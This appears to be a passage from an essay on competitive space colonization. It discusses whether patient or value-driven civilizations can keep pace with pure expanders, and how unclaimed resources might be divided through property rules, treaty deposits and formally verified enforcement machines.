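This reply depends on the larger neighbor remaining unable to attack profitably. After 500 years, the fast agents have about 150 times the resources of the slow ones. If one cent of defense stops one dollar of attack, the slow agents can hold out only against rivals up to 100 times as rich. If the fast agents are conditional aggressors, they would become dangerous when the slow agents were least able to resist.

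Slow agents must also own what they need. Carlsmith points out that markets serve people in proportion to what they can spend. If the energy of a nearby star went to the highest bidders, agents with less than 1 percent of all wealth could expect less than 1 percent of the energy. Owning a small part of that energy outright would protect them better than bidding for it every year.

### Expanding now and enjoying it later

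Agents with good values might also copy the pure expanders' strategy, claiming everything they can first and enjoying it after the race ends. Patience can generally substitute for values suited to competition, and easy defense makes patience safer here because an agent can expect to keep what it saves. Assadi describes groups that compete hard until a strong defensive advantage protects them, and only then turn to what they care about.

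He also notes that people might have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future, and that they may not be willing to. If the race is short, they would not have to give up all of it. Suppose pure expanders reinvest all of a 4 percent return, while a good agent reinvests 99 percent of it and spends the rest on living well. If they start with equal shares, the good agent still has about 40 percent after 1,000 years. After 10,000 years it would have about 2 percent, but growth at such rates could not last that long.

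The strategy also fails if burning resources makes ships much faster, since a patient agent wants those resources intact. People who treat expansion as a means to something better for many generations may also come to value it for its own sake, and would then win the race without wanting to stop expanding.

### Dividing what nobody owns

Hanson's result depends on there being no enforceable property rights in unsettled systems, so rules about claims could change it. The American government tried two such rules in Oklahoma. In 1889 it let tens of thousands of settlers race for plots of land, and some cheated by entering early. In 1901 it distributed other land there by lottery, which removed the advantage of speed. In both cases the land was available only because the government had first pushed Native American nations to give it up. Anyone making rules to divide unclaimed resources therefore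 also has to determine whether someone already has a claim to them.

In space, rivals could divide the sky by direction. If each of the two groups in the earlier example has half the sky to itself, both expand at their own speed without racing for the same stars. The faster group then claims about 3 percent more volume than the slower one, or 50.8 percent of the total, instead of nearly everything beyond the nearest stars.

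Existing law is much less specific. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but leaves open to dispute who may own the resources that companies extract there. The law of the sea has a cleverer rule for minerals on the international seabed. A mining company from a rich country may have to propose two sites of equal estimated value, and an international authority then reserves one of them for developing countries. The company has little reason to pass off a better site as equal to the other, because the authority might reserve the better one.

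When defense is easy, rules like these are harder to enforce once broken, because a group that took more than its share could defend the excess. Enforcement would have to come early, while settlers still depended on launch sites and suppliers at home. Hanson (2008) similarly argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the kinds of agents that fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A world government could provide the coordination, but Buterin rejects that much central power, and Assadi warns that such a government could become a stable global tyranny.

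Assadi discusses ways for independent powers to make binding promises. One is for each party to deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed for climate treaties. This works only if the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating, and few deposits could be large enough when a cheater could gain a galaxy.

Rivals could also build machines together that enforce a treaty automatically, though one side might secretly sabotage them. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon but would accept fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. Assadi reports a suggestion that this trick might not have worked in a language that allows formal verification. If so, formal verification, one of Buterin's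 favorite defensive technologies, would be useful for dividing resources as well as protecting them, although the parties would still have to agree on a specification of what each may claim.
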